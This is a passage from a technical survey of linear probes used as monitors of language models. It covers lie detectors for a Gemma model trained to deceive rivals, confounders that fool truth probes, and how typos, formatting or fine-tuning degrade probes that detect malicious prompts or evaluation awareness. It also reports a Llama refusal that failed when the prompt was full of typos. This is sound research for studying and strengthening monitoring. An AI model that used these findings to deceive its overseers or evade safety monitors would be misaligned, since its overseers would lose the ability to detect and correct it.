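| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

An engineer who wants a truth probe might train it on conversations with allies, where the model is honest. But the secret bit and the prescribed answer are identical there, so the labels for a "truth probe" and for a "prescribed-answer probe" are the same, and training produces the same probe. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. The two interpretations make opposite predictions for rivals, where the labels are complements:

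AUC for the prescribed answer = 1 − AUC for truth

A probe with an AUC of 0.1 for truth therefore has an AUC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer. A researcher who looked only at the AUC for truth might conclude that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

Jayabahu used reinforcement learning to train Gemma-2-9B until it lied to every rival in the test. At the final layer, probes trained only on conversations with allies had an average AUC of 0.006 for truth on conversations with rivals. Probes trained on conversations with both allies and rivals, with the secret bit as the label, had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations. The letters that stood for 0 and 1 changed at random from trial to trial, so the probes could not succeed by reading which letter the model was about to write.

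In the table, the secret bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals. No weighted sum of the prescribed answer and the user's role can reproduce that pattern, so the mixed probe must use something else in the activations and is not just the ally-trained probe with its sign reversed. The experiment shows that the truth was still readable. It does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the two targets, because the mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples and Jayabahu did not compare probes trained on equal numbers.

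A probe can still read the intended target despite aliasing. In two other trained models, which gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, the ally-trained probes still had AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for truth. The target a probe reads can also change with the wording of the instructions. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B fourteen differently worded instructions to deceive rivals and trained a new ally probe for each. The AUCs for truth ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single frozen probe, trained under one reference instruction, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000 on all fourteen. In the most extreme case, the new probe and the frozen probe both classified held-out allies perfectly, yet had AUCs of 0.080 and 0.986 on the same rivals. An own probe, which engineers use as the ceiling for a frozen one, can therefore perform worse than the frozen probe if its training data leave the target ambiguous.

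Mixed training needs labelled examples of deception, which developers may lack for a model that nobody has yet caught lying. Also, the prompt in the main game states the bit, so the mixed probe may only read a stored copy of it. Jayabahu tested this with prompts from which the model had to work out the bit by comparing the lengths of two queues. New mixed probes were at chance through layer 16 and reached an AUC of 1.000 in later layers, which is evidence against simple copying. But when Jayabahu applied mixed probes from the original game to the queue problems without retraining them, their AUC fell as low as 0.282, so training a probe to separate truth from the prescribed answer in one game had not produced a general truth probe.

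### Confounders in lie detectors

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, applied the same idea to lie detectors from earlier research. They had language models play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, and collected their answers along with truthful answers from the models' default assistant character. A probe could separate these answers just by detecting which character the system prompt described. So in a second version, they placed both the true and the false answer after the same character's prompt.

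They also built three datasets in which truth runs against a confounder, a feature that usually accompanies it:

- **Likelihood:** earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes the false answer more likely than the true one.
- **Persona belief:** the model plays someone who privately believes something false, such as that 7 × 6 = 13.
- **Compliance:** the prompt demands a format, such as square brackets, and only the false answer uses it.

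The table gives the AUC for truth in Llama 3.3 70B for some of the probes, which differ mainly in their training data.

| Training data of the probe | Original prompts | Same character | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false facts in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Facts after "honest" or "dishonest" instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
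| Characters with a motive to be honest or to deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to the follow-up "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| True and false replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe, with forced wrong answers | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

All six probes look like reasonable lie detectors on the original prompts. On the compliance test, every earlier probe except one scored below 0.5, and that one had an AUC of 0.000 on the persona-belief test. Jayabahu's identity applies here too, because the true answer always breaks the instruction and the false one always follows it, so the probe with an AUC of 0.032 for truth has an AUC of 0.968 for compliance.

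The new probe's training data include questions for which the system prompt requires the wrong answer, so the true answer is unlikely and also violates the prompt. Its perfect scores for likelihood and compliance are therefore unsurprising, as von Klinski and colleagues acknowledge. The 0.976 on the characters is better evidence, because the probe was not trained on them, and it scored at least 0.900 on both versions of the character test in all three models. Still, confounder tests cover only the confounders that somebody has thought of. On Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three confounder tests, yet its AUC was 0.171 when true and false answers followed the same character's prompt, so something else must have affected it.

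### Removing or replacing the direction

All the tests so far change the examples. Causal tests change the activations while the model runs. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) introduced the method of removing a property from the activations and watching the model's behavior. In the simplest version, which uses a single direction *w* of length 1, the activation *h* becomes

*h*′ = *h* − (*w*·*h*)*w*

so that the probe's direction no longer carries any information. If the model then gets worse at its task, researchers often infer that it needed the concept, and if nothing happens, that it did not.

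*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that neither inference holds. Suppose a network stores a variable *y* twice, so that *h* = (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first entry. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can read *y* from the second entry without any loss. The network's performance collapses if it uses the first entry and is unchanged if it uses the second, but *y* is still there in both cases. Jiang found this in small networks trained on formal tasks, such as counting how deeply brackets are nested. In a transformer trained on brackets, a new probe was 100% accurate both before and after the removal.

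Jiang then removed directions one after another, training a new probe each time, until no linear probe did better than chance. Two pretrained models lost 71% and 89% of their accuracy when all these directions were removed, but less than 3% when the same number of random directions were removed. In a pretrained model that tracked whether a count was odd or even, removing only the original probe's direction had lowered accuracy by 0.02%. The task therefore depended on the concept but not on that one direction. The procedure removes only what a linear probe can detect, so it could miss a copy of the concept stored in a nonlinear form.

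Redundant storage also appears in ordinary language models. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding a direction for a language was enough to change the output's language, but removing the direction did not fully suppress that language.

A complementary test, activation patching, replaces part of an activation with the corresponding part from another prompt. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), removal tests whether the information is necessary for the behavior, while patching tests whether it is sufficient. But patching along a single direction can mislead, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows with a network of three hidden units. For input *x*, the units have values *x*, 0 and *x*, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always 0, so only the third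 contributes to the output.

The input 1 has hidden values (1, 0, 1). Patching it with the input 5 along the direction that weights the first two units equally raises both units by 2, giving (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Replacing the third unit would give the same output, but the patch left that unit unchanged. Instead, the difference in the first unit, which doesn't affect the output, activated the second unit, which does. To detect this, researchers can drop the part of the direction that cannot affect the output and patch again. Here, that leaves only the second unit, which is 0 for both inputs, so the patch no longer changes the output.

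The same thing can happen in a real language model. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in which patching one direction in an MLP layer reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. It also cites a reply that such effects can still be meaningful. The practical lesson for probes is to compare the effect of patching the probe's direction with that of patching the whole layer before drawing any conclusion.

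A probe's direction can also combine features that the model uses with others that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split the activations of Gemma-2-9B with a sparse autoencoder, which describes each activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with a truth probe, and again by how strongly they affected the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing 16 of these shared features changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing 16 features that ranked high only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Yet the probe-only features moved the probe's score almost five times as much as the shared ones did. In a sample of 800 statements, removing the shared features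 turned "True" into "False" 86 times and "False" into "True" only 4 times, so even these features did not control honesty as such.

The layers where a probe can read a concept can also differ from the layers where the network uses it. In image networks that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that the activations at the objects influenced the answer in the middle layers, where probes could barely read the count from them. In the final layers, probes could read the count from these activations, but changing them no longer affected the answer. Similarly, Jayabahu found that in the Gemma-2-9B that lied to every rival, the mixed probe read the truth perfectly, but pushing activations along its direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

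A probe can work as a monitor even if the model does not use the feature it reads. Attachment requires only that the probe's score follows the intended feature, so a probe that reads an unused representation of whether a statement is true would still detect lies. The risk is that later training can change this representation without affecting the model's answers, so there is no obvious reason for it to stay the same.

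### Tracing what produces the score

Behavioral tests show what the model does with a direction, but a probe's attachment depends on what drives its score. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) replace a model's MLPs with transcoders, which reproduce an MLP's output as a sum of a few features that people can often interpret. They then follow the influence of these features through the layers to find what raised the probe's score. Researchers usually use this kind of tracing to find what made the model choose its next token.

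Removing the features that mattered only to a toxicity probe on Gemma-2-2B lowered the probe's average score from 102.5 to 41.3 and never changed the next token. Removing the features that mattered only to the next token changed that token every time and lowered the score by just 0.7. Such a clean split is more likely when the features are selected because they belong to only one of the two graphs, the probe's or the next token's. Features common to both graphs affected both the score and the output. The result was weaker for truthfulness. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the features specific to the truthfulness probe left its score practically unchanged.

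The features themselves are more useful for judging whether a probe is tied to the intended features. Palit and colleagues trained the toxicity probe on paired texts meant to keep it from relying on keywords, yet two features in the first layer carried most of its signal, one for insults about a person's intelligence or sanity and one for expletives and slurs. The most informative feature for the sentiment probe was about equally active for positive and negative film reviews, so it probably detects that the text is a review. One of the main features for truthfulness responded to place names, which fits a dataset with many statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". Listing a probe's main features can suggest confounders that nobody had thought to test. However, the transcoder may merge or miss features, and a person still has to interpret each one.

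### Concepts without a sharp boundary

These tests assume that the intended variable has a definite value for every example, but many concepts do not. For example, it is unclear whether "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" is true, since the city exists only in a cartoon. One objection is that if a probe's makers cannot say which examples the concept covers, there may be no fact about whether the probe reads it.

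*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard et al., 2025) measures how much such labeling decisions matter. Its method, P-StaT, first trains a probe to separate true statements from everything else, including fictional statements and statements about invented things, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". It then relabels one of these doubtful groups as true, retrains the probe, and counts the ordinary true statements that the old probe accepted and the new one rejects.

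Across 21 language models, the median share of these lost statements stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medical uses of drugs and 8% for definitions of words. The lost statements were often doubtful themselves, such as "A violin is a string", or involved rare words and ambiguous names, so moving the boundary had little effect on clear cases. When Dies and colleagues instead put 100 of the doubtful statements into a prompt and asked the models directly, the models often stopped endorsing more than half of the true statements they had endorsed before.

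The probe results are reassuring, but the test is lenient. Relabelling doubtful statements as true mostly pushes the probe to accept more, so it would naturally reject few of the statements it already accepted. The test also doesn't compare the directions of the old and new probes. The results do support a modest reply to the objection, that a concept can have clear cases even if its boundary is a matter of choice. Response and leakage are meaningful for the clear cases, and the probe's makers have to state their choice for the rest. Von Klinski and colleagues, for example, define a lie as a statement that contradicts the default assistant's beliefs, even if the character it is playing would believe the statement. A probe that followed the character's beliefs would read a different variable, which might be the right one for another purpose.

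### When several directions pass every test

More than one direction may match a concept, even when the concept is precise and the set of tests is full. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that different vectors can represent and read the same feature, and that the direction along which a network writes a feature can be almost at right angles to the direction that reads it. The two directions cannot be that far apart if both vectors must have lengths near 1. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) found in experiments on two models that vectors with clearly different directions changed behavior in the same way. It concludes that behavior alone cannot show that one particular vector represents a concept.

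"Intended" can therefore sensibly refer to a variable, but not to a single direction. The makers specify the variable through labels and through cases in which rival variables take different values. Any direction whose score follows that variable, and no rival, is then attached. The theory in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) supports a similar conclusion. Under its assumptions, data from many tasks can identify the subspace that holds a set of concepts, but not a unique set of axes within it. If two variables agree in every case that anyone can construct, tests cannot distinguish them, and "intended" cannot be made more precise until someone finds a case that separates them.

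Directions that are equally well attached can still differ in locality. In Jiang's example, where *h* = (*y*, *y*), one probe might read the first entry, another the second entry, and a third the average of the two. All three give identical scores in the original model, so no test on examples can distinguish them there. If an update reverses the sign of the first entry, the activation becomes (−*y*, *y*). The first probe's AUC then falls from 1 to 0, and the second's stays at 1. The third probe gives every input a score of 0, so its AUC is 0.5.

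## What happens to a probe when the input changes slightly?

Ordinary typing errors can make a probe miss many more malicious prompts, even when the model can still interpret the request correctly. The effect depends more on how close the errors are to the position the probe reads than on how many there are. Changes in wording or format can reduce detection more than typing errors do. However, a changed score doesn't always mean that the probe reads the wrong feature, because the edit may have changed the network's own representation or the concept itself.

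### A few typing errors

*Latent Undertow* tests a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that separates malicious prompts, such as jailbreaks and scams, from benign ones. The probe reads a single activation, at the last token of the user's message in layer 31, the model's final layer. The 168,440 prompts came from 29 public datasets, and each test used prompts held out from training.

Each test prompt received up to five edits together. The possible edits were to change a final question mark to a period, introduce a neighbouring-key typo in the last word, introduce another in an earlier word, capitalize a letter before punctuation, and add or remove a final period. The average was 3.33 character edits per prompt.

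After the edits, the probe's AUC fell only from 0.9980 to 0.9925, but the share of malicious prompts it detected at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 97.4% to 85.4%. The share it missed therefore rose more than fivefold. Choosing a new threshold for the edited prompts would not help, because the 85.4% figure was already calculated with one. The typical malicious prompt's score barely changed, but one in twenty malicious prompts lost at least 0.49 on a scale from 0 to 1.

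*Latent Undertow* attributes this to how a typo's effect spreads through the text. In three models from different families, a neighbouring-key typo rotated the activation at its own position by 43° to 56° on average and left its length about the same. Some rotation is inevitable there because the model receives a different token. The effect fell below 15% of its initial size within about ten tokens.

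A probe at the end of the message is therefore most exposed to errors near the end. In Llama, a typo ten tokens before the probe's position rotated the activation there by 4.7°. Replacing the final question mark with a period rotated it by 7.9°, and replacing it with a slash rotated it by 26.4°. Activations for two different prompts were 34.6° apart on average. A rotation by an angle θ displaces an activation by 2 sin(θ/2) times its length, so 4.7° displaces it by 8% of its length and 26.4° by 46%. Measuring augmentation robustness would show how much of this displacement lies along the probe's direction.

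In a short message, the effect of a small change has little text over which to fade. Changing "France" to "Crance" in a question about the country's capital rotated the final activation by 44.2°, but the model still treated "Crance" as "France" and answered "Paris".

### Reading more than one position

*Latent Undertow* also tested probes that read more of the text and added a harsher test with a typo in every second word. The table shows how many percentage points each probe's detection rate fell, measured at a false-positive rate of 1%.

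| Probe | Bundle of edits | Typo in every second word |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 12.0 | 6.9 |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| MLP on every token, then an average | 0.3 | 16.8 |
| Attention over all tokens | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Maximum over all tokens | 0.5 | 3.9 |

The single-position probe lost more points from a bundle of about three edits, mostly near the end of the input, than from typos in half the words. A more flexible classifier did not help, since an MLP that read only the last token lost 12.5 points on the bundle, about as many as the linear probe.

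Reading every position nearly eliminated the loss from the bundle, because most activations were far from any error. When half the words contained errors, a plain average included all the corrupted positions. Probes that use attention or a maximum, which can give more weight to positions where the signal is still clear, lost much less.

A single-position probe can also be moved away from the errors. *Latent Undertow* adds a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, trains the probe at the end of that text, and removes the text before the model replies. With this change, the linear probe caught 99.26% of malicious prompts without typos and 98.65% with the bundle. Distance alone doesn't explain the whole benefit, since the same text left about half as much rotation when it was in a separate system message as when it continued the user's message.

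Unfamiliar datasets lowered AUC far more than typos did. *Latent Undertow* trained probes with one dataset left out at a time and tested them on that dataset. Even without typos, the average AUC was between 0.81 and 0.92, depending on the type of probe. Switching datasets changes the input a lot, so this result is weak evidence about locality. It does cast doubt on attachment, since a probe that read only malicious intent should do better on a new collection of malicious prompts. The paper concludes that its probes learned a mixture of intent and surface features of particular datasets.

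### Typical changes and worst-case changes

The typing errors in these tests imitate a hurried user, not an attacker who searches for the most damaging edit. Raman and colleagues measured several kinds of change in their concept bottleneck models. They define a concept's local region in an image as a smallest set of pixels that is enough to predict it. Write *g*<sub>j</sub>(*x*) for the model's prediction of concept *j* in image *x*, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *L*<sub>j</sub> for the concept's local region. The metrics are:

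locality leakage = average over *j* of the largest |*g*<sub>j</sub>(*x*′) − *g*<sub>j</sub>(*x*)|, where *x*′ is any image identical to *x* inside *L*<sub>j</sub>

locality intervention = average over *j* of the largest |*g*<sub>j</sub>(*x*′) − *g*<sub>j</sub>(*x*)|, where *x*′ is an image from the dataset with the same value of concept *j*

irrelevant masking = average over *j* and *k* of |*g*<sub>j</sub>(*x* with *L*<sub>k</sub> masked) − *g*<sub>j</sub>(*x*)|, where *L*<sub>k</sub> does not overlap *L*<sub>j</sub>

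Leakage in this sense is adversarial because an algorithm searches for the worst image, however unnatural. Intervention uses only real images, and masking produces somewhat unnatural images but does not search for the worst one. A fourth quantity, relevant masking, is computed by hiding *L*<sub>j</sub> itself. It should be high, and the other three should be close to 0.

On the images of squares and triangles, leakage was at least 0.4 for every network Raman and colleagues tried and above 0.9 for those with seven layers. Deeper image networks leaked more even when they had no more weights than shallow ones, although plain MLPs did not show this pattern. Neither a penalty on large weights nor training on adversarial images brought leakage below 0.6 without reducing accuracy. Even when the search had to keep the image close to the original, it could find images with leakage near 1.

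Intervention gave much lower values. The change was 0.06 for the shapes and 0.14 for photographs when the training images covered half of the possible concept combinations, and wider coverage reduced it. Part of even this small change may be legitimate, because two real images with the same concept value can also differ inside the local region, for example in the exact shade of a red fruit. In photographs of everyday scenes, masking an object changed the prediction for that object by 0.144, while masking an unrelated object changed it by 0.095.

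An improvement on one metric can hide a decline on another. A newer design, the concept embedding model, lowered leakage on the shapes from 1.000 to 0.724. But masking the relevant shape changed its predictions by 0.380, compared with 0.500 for the ordinary seven-layer model, and masking an irrelevant shape changed them by 0.355, compared with 0.052.

Raman and colleagues also proved that a predictor can be accurate without using the concept's own region at all. Suppose *s* other concept values serve as clues. Each occurs in at least a share β of images, and whenever it occurs, it gives the right answer with probability at least 1 − α. A predictor that knows these other concepts and uses the first clue it finds has an error of at most

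α + (1 − β)<sup>s</sup>

If five clues each occur in half the images and are right 95% of the time, the error is at most 0.05 + 0.5<sup>5</sup>, or about 8%. Varied combinations of concepts in the training data help because they make the clues less reliable, which raises the bound.

### Three explanations for a changed score

When an edit lowers a probe's score on a harmful prompt, the probe may have been relying on a surface cue, such as a typical phrase, that the edit removed. Or the network may now represent harmfulness differently at the position the probe reads, or no longer represent it there. The edit may also have made the prompt less harmful, in which case the lower score is correct. The frozen probe's accuracy on the edited text can't distinguish these cases, but other measurements can.

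| Explanation | Human label of the edited text | New probe trained on edited text | Old probe when cue and concept conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The probe read a surface cue | Unchanged | Accurate | Follows the cue |
| The representation moved but is still readable | Unchanged | Accurate | Follows the concept |
| The concept is no longer readable there | Unchanged | Inaccurate | Follows the concept |
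| The edit changed the concept | Changed | Accurate on the new labels | Follows the concept |

These are the patterns in pure cases, but real failures can combine them. The last column and the new probe both require examples in which the cue and the concept vary independently. Without them, the new probe may learn a cue instead of the concept. Jayabahu cites a comparison of about 2,000 probes in which the choice of contrasting training prompts accounted for 70.6% of the variance in AUC.

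Measuring how far the activations moved, for example by their cosine, cannot replace these tests. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) found that rewrites that kept the meaning shifted a model's internal geometry strongly, sometimes more than edits that changed the meaning. Typos can also split a word into different tokens. *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) points out that a difference between the activations with and without the typo may then come partly from comparing positions that no longer correspond.

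The human label is the easiest check, and *Latent Undertow* approximated it by having a language model compare three models' replies to original and edited prompts. With the bundle of edits, the models understood the request the same way in 96% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of prompt. With a typo in every second word, this fell to 84% to 98%, and some replies changed in ways that matter. For example, Llama refused to help break into the Pentagon when the question was spelled correctly, but described the building's security measures in general terms when the question was full of typos.

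A change in meaning is therefore unlikely to explain most of the detection lost with the full bundle. *Latent Undertow* also trained a new probe on prompts with random combinations of similar edits. This probe caught 93.8% of malicious prompts with the full bundle, versus 85.4% for the original, so much of the information the original probe missed was still readable at the same position. The experiment did not separate surface cues from intent, so it remains unclear whether the original probe had relied on a surface cue or the representation had moved.

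### Format and wording as surface cues

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) tested probes on prompts whose format conflicted with the concept being probed. Earlier studies had trained probes to detect whether a model treats a prompt as a test or as a request from a real user. But their test prompts came from benchmarks and had rigid layouts such as multiple choice, while their user prompts were conversational. Devbunova therefore had a language model rewrite real users' requests in benchmark format, and used opening lines from a dialogue benchmark as conversational tests. The table shows the share of prompts that probes on Llama-3.1-8B classified as tests.

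| Prompt | Probe trained on benchmark tests and ordinary requests | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Test, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Test, conversational format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User request, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| User request, conversational format | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The first probe followed the format almost perfectly. Rewriting the users' requests in a formal academic tone without changing their layout had almost no effect, so the cue was the template rather than the style. The second probe separated tests from requests in both formats, so the activations still contained information that distinguished the two.

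It is less certain that the second probe detected the purpose of the prompt. All the conversational tests came from one dataset, so the probe could have been detecting features of that dataset instead. The rewriting also arguably changed the concept, since a person who saw only the new version of a user's question, with four answer options added, might call it a test. Devbunova's labels follow the origin of the prompt, which is a reasonable choice but not the only one.

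Evidence on rewording is mixed. In *The Confidence Manifold*, a probe for whether an answer is correct had an AUC of 0.998 on its training answers and 0.926 on reworded answers to new questions. The questions changed as well as the wording, so rewording may not account for the whole difference. The rewording was also mild, only adding phrases such as "To be precise" before the answer.

*Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (Zolfaghari, 2026) reports a much steeper fall in probe performance. For each of five language models, Zolfaghari fine-tuned one copy on correct answers and another on incorrect ones, then trained a probe to tell the two copies' activations apart. The probes' AUCs were at least 0.9997 on the original questions but only 0.52 to 0.59 on paraphrases. Replacing single words lowered AUC about as much as translating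 the questions into another language and back.

Zolfaghari concludes that the probe's direction depended heavily on the exact phrasing of the questions. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's finding that the probes reached AUCs of 0.91 to 1.00 on school and college exam questions, which share even less wording with the training questions than the paraphrases do. The probes may also have detected traces of fine-tuning rather than dishonesty, because they could separate two copies almost perfectly even when the fine-tuning data had nothing to do with honesty. But such traces should also survive paraphrasing, so they don't explain the fall on the paraphrased questions. Training a new probe on the paraphrases would show whether the distinction was still readable.

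### Truth in unfamiliar wording

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, trained and tested new probes on each version of the altered text, so a loss of AUC cannot come from a frozen probe that no longer fits. They tested ten models from the OLMo, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families on four datasets of true and false statements or answers. Two of their three methods were a linear probe and a small neural network, which both read the activation at the last token. For the third, P(True), which needs no probe, they asked the model whether a statement was correct and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies.

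The alterations were one to five character errors, stray punctuation at intervals of 5 to 25 characters, the inverted word order of Yoda in *Star Wars*, translation into French or Spanish, and negation. To compare them on a single scale, Haller and colleagues used perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to the model. For a text of *N* tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*<sub>i</sub>)

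where *p*<sub>i</sub> is the probability the model gave to token *i* after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model gave each token a probability of 1 in 10, as a geometric average. Perplexity stands in for distance from the model's training data. Where that data was public, statements with higher perplexity did contain word sequences that were rarer in it, with a correlation of −0.69.

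They then fitted a line to AUC against average perplexity. A steeper negative slope means the separation between true and false statements shrank faster as the text became less familiar. These are some of the slopes for the neural-network probe on simple facts (the True-False dataset) and on exam questions (MMLU).

| Model | True-False | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | −0.07 | +0.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.43 | −1.76 |
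| OLMo 2 13B | −0.62 | −1.20 |
| OLMo 7B Instruct | −1.37 | −0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −1.53 | −5.30 |

Haller and colleagues call the slopes standardized, but some fall below −1, which is impossible when both variables are standardized, so the slopes are more useful for ranking than as amounts. A flat slope can also mean that the probe performed poorly from the start. The smallest Llama model started with an AUC of only 0.59, already close to the chance level of 0.5, so they excluded it when comparing sizes.

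On the True-False statements, all three methods started at an AUC of at least 0.96 with Llama 3.1 8B and declined as perplexity rose. The slope was about −0.45 for both kinds of probe and −0.64 for P(True). The decline in P(True) is the best evidence that the problem lies partly in the model, because that method has no trained probe that could have learned a cue. When Haller and colleagues kept only the exam questions that the model had answered correctly in their original form, the slopes were about as steep as before.

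Two alterations did not fit the pattern. Translation lowered the AUC more than its perplexity would predict, so perplexity is an incomplete measure of distance. Negation, which reverses a statement's truth and therefore its label, changed neither the statements' perplexity nor the new probes' AUC. Earlier research had found that a truth probe trained on ordinary statements failed on negated ones. Together, these results suggest that the probe was responsible for that failure, because new probes could still detect truth in negated statements.

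Haller and colleagues' results show that truth became harder to read at the last token of one layer. From this they infer more broadly that models store knowledge in a shallow form tied to familiar wording. They chose the layer that worked best on the original text and kept it for the altered versions, so the information could have been clearer in another layer. Many of the True-False statements are short, which puts typos close to the last token, and *Latent Undertow* found that a typo disturbs nearby positions most. Five random errors could also garble the one name on which a short statement's truth depends, which would change the concept.

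The largest Llama model's results are another reason for caution. On the True-False statements, its neural-network probe declined faster than the 8B model's (a slope of −1.53 against −0.43), even though the model's own judgements, measured by P(True), were steadier (−0.37 against −0.64).

Activation patching can help locate the loss. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) runs a model on an altered prompt, replaces the activations at one layer with those from the original prompt, and counts how many wrong answers become right. If patching restores the answers, the alteration disturbed something at that layer that the correct answers depend on. If the model answers the altered prompt correctly without patching but a new probe fails, the information the model uses is probably at another position or layer, or in a form the probe cannot read.

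## What happens to a probe when the weights change slightly?

Rounding differences in a model's arithmetic almost never change how a probe classifies a text, and quantization to 8 or 4 bits usually reduces a probe's accuracy only slightly. Fine-tuning is more likely to degrade a probe. In the first systematic benchmark of frozen probes, light fine-tuning lowered the AUC by at least 0.05 in roughly half of the cases, although a new probe could usually still detect the concept.

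### Rounding differences

Khatri tested whether rounding differences between batch sizes and number formats affect probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-3-4B. The probes classified film reviews as positive or negative, or text messages as spam or not. Khatri trained 768 of them at a batch size of 4, each in float16, bfloat16 or the more precise float32. Khatri then applied the frozen probes to activations from other batch sizes (up to 16) and other formats, which gave 5,568 measurements.

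At the last token of the prompt, probe accuracy did not change in 74% of the measurements. The largest change was 0.47 percentage points, or five of the 1,066 film reviews in the test set. Khatri also compared individual verdicts from final-layer probes trained on float32 activations. The table shows the share of verdicts that differed between two runs.

| Difference between the runs | Last prompt token | 20th generated token |
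|---|---|---|
| Batch size, in float32 | 0% | 0% |
| Batch size, in float16 | 0.018% | 0.63% |
| Batch size, in bfloat16 | 0.143% | 3.63% |
| float32 or float16 | 0.012% | 0.72% |
| float32 or bfloat16 | 0.117% | 4.37% |

Across all such pairs of runs, about one verdict in 1,300 flipped at the prompt. In float32, changing the batch size flipped none of 201,960 verdicts. For Llama and Qwen, at least 99.9% of the float32 activations at the prompt were bit-for-bit identical across batch sizes. Gemma's differed by about five parts in ten million, too little to change any verdict. Gemma ran on a different graphics processor, so it's unclear whether the model or the hardware caused this difference. Other hardware or software might not give identical results even in float32.

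The higher rates at the 20th token come almost entirely from changes in the text. Only 0.15% of verdicts flipped where the two runs had chosen the same tokens at every recorded position, compared with 12.9% where the tokens differed. Although 2.76% of verdicts at the 20th token flipped, accuracy there changed by only 0.31 percentage points on average, because 6,671 flips in one direction nearly cancelled 6,813 in the other. The average change in AUC was at most 0.0005.

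The probes' classifications were also more stable than the models' outputs. Changing the batch size in bfloat16 changed the model's first generated token about 15 times as often as it changed a probe's classification of the same prompt. Khatri explains that a model selects from roughly 100,000 tokens, and the highest-scoring ones are often nearly tied, whereas most texts score far from a probe's threshold.

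That margin may be smaller for a safety monitor. Sentiment and spam are easy to classify, and a monitor with a strict threshold on harder prompts would have more scores close to that threshold. Companies also often process more than 16 prompts at once, which may change the rounding patterns. Khatri left out Gemma's float16 results because the activations exceeded 65,504, the largest number the format can hold. This kind of failure is at least easy to notice, because the activations are no longer valid numbers.

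### Quantization

Quantization rounds each weight to one of a small set of allowed values. With 4 bits per weight, there are 16 values. If a block of weights ranges from −0.8 to 0.7, evenly spaced values are 0.1 apart, and a weight of 0.234 becomes 0.2. With 8 bits, there are 256 values, about 0.006 apart. NF4, a common 4-bit format, places its values closer together near zero, where most weights lie.

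Duan tested five forms of quantization and seven forms of fine-tuning on Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Both models underwent 8-bit and NF4 quantization. Qwen also underwent GPTQ and AWQ, which use sample text to limit the damage from rounding, and a method called W8A8, which rounds the activations as well as the weights to 8 bits. The four monitors were linear probes at the last token of the prompt, and they detected:

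- **Harmfulness:** whether a prompt is harmful.
- **Personal data:** whether a text contains details that identify someone.
- **High stakes:** whether a situation is serious, in artificial examples built from templates.
- **Refusal:** whether a prompt is truly unsafe or only resembles an unsafe one.

Each test, or "cell", combines one model, monitor, update, layer and training sample. Two models, four monitors, twelve updates, six layers and five training samples make 2,880 cells. Three of the methods had no public quantized copy of Gemma, which removed 360 cells and left 2,520. Before the full run, Duan defined a "big drop" as a loss of at least 0.05 in AUC and an "operational failure" as a final AUC below 0.70.

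| Update | Cells | Median change in AUC | Big drops | Operational failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit and NF4 | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| W8A8 | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

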